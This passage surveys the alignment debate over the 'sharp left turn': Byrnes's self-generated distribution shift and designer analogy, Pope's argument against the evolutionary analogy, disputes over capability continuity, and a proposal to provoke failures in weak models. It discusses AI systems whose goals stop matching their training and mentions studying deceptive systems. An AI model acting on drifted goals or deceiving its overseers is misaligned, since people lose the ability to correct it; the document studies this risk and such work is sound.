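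An AI system that acquired it would keep discovering options that its training never covered. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, because the system's own discoveries change the situations it faces. He imagines a designer, Ev, who gives the first humans a taste for sweet food and a drive to explore. Ev sees that these work well in prehistoric Africa, then returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream and video games. Humans still have the same drives but have invented ways to satisfy them that Ev never planned. Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects beliefs but not goals applies throughout such a change.

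Byrnes considers the speed of this transition secondary. He would bet that it will be more gradual than a single training run and may take a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time. Everything he fears is compatible with a smooth capability curve. A fixed benchmark can't test his claim, because every model gets the same questions, and he is concerned with choices that arise only after a system has invented something new. He thinks close human supervision is an important difference from Ev's long absence, though he doubts that people will keep up with every step.

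Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects the evolutionary analogy that Soares relies on. Pope argues that the human leap happened because evolution was extremely wasteful, since almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. He estimates that a human brain makes over a billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, whereas evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution had improved the species.

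AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, since they put most of their computation into training one large model. So Pope doesn't think a future system could leap ahead by suddenly keeping learning that was previously wasted. He thinks progress could still become fast if AI systems improve AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects a smaller leap than humans made, and he expects most alignment techniques to carry over. He considers evolution a poor guide to AI because its sudden leap came from a mistake that AI developers aren't making.

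Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, which is why he invented Ev. He objects that Pope explains how humans transmit ideas but neglects how they select and build on them. Better metrics can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what caused the human leap and whether a similar cause could operate in AI. Metrics are more relevant to Pope's expectation that larger models will improve continuously. The smooth curves behind many reported jumps support that expectation. The abrupt changes in attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found complicate it, although those changes were in narrow skills.

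Others see discontinuity as the central disagreement. They ask whether anyone would still worry about a left turn if they knew capabilities would improve slowly and continuously. On this view, gradual progress lets developers find each alignment failure in a weak system and correct it before a stronger one arrives. The dispute over metrics matters here because it affects how much warning developers get from each model about the next.

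The forum essay *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that the danger depends on how capable systems are when the first turn comes. If it comes near human level, researchers won't have been able to study deceptive systems in practice or use strong AI tools in their alignment work. The essay proposes deliberately provoking failures in weak models, so that the first turn happens while it is still harmless. One critic replied that researchers could also study human-level systems safely inside simulations, which others doubt. A reliable capability forecast would help researchers time such experiments, but the results would be useful only if weak systems fail in the same way as strong ones, and Soares expects that they won't.
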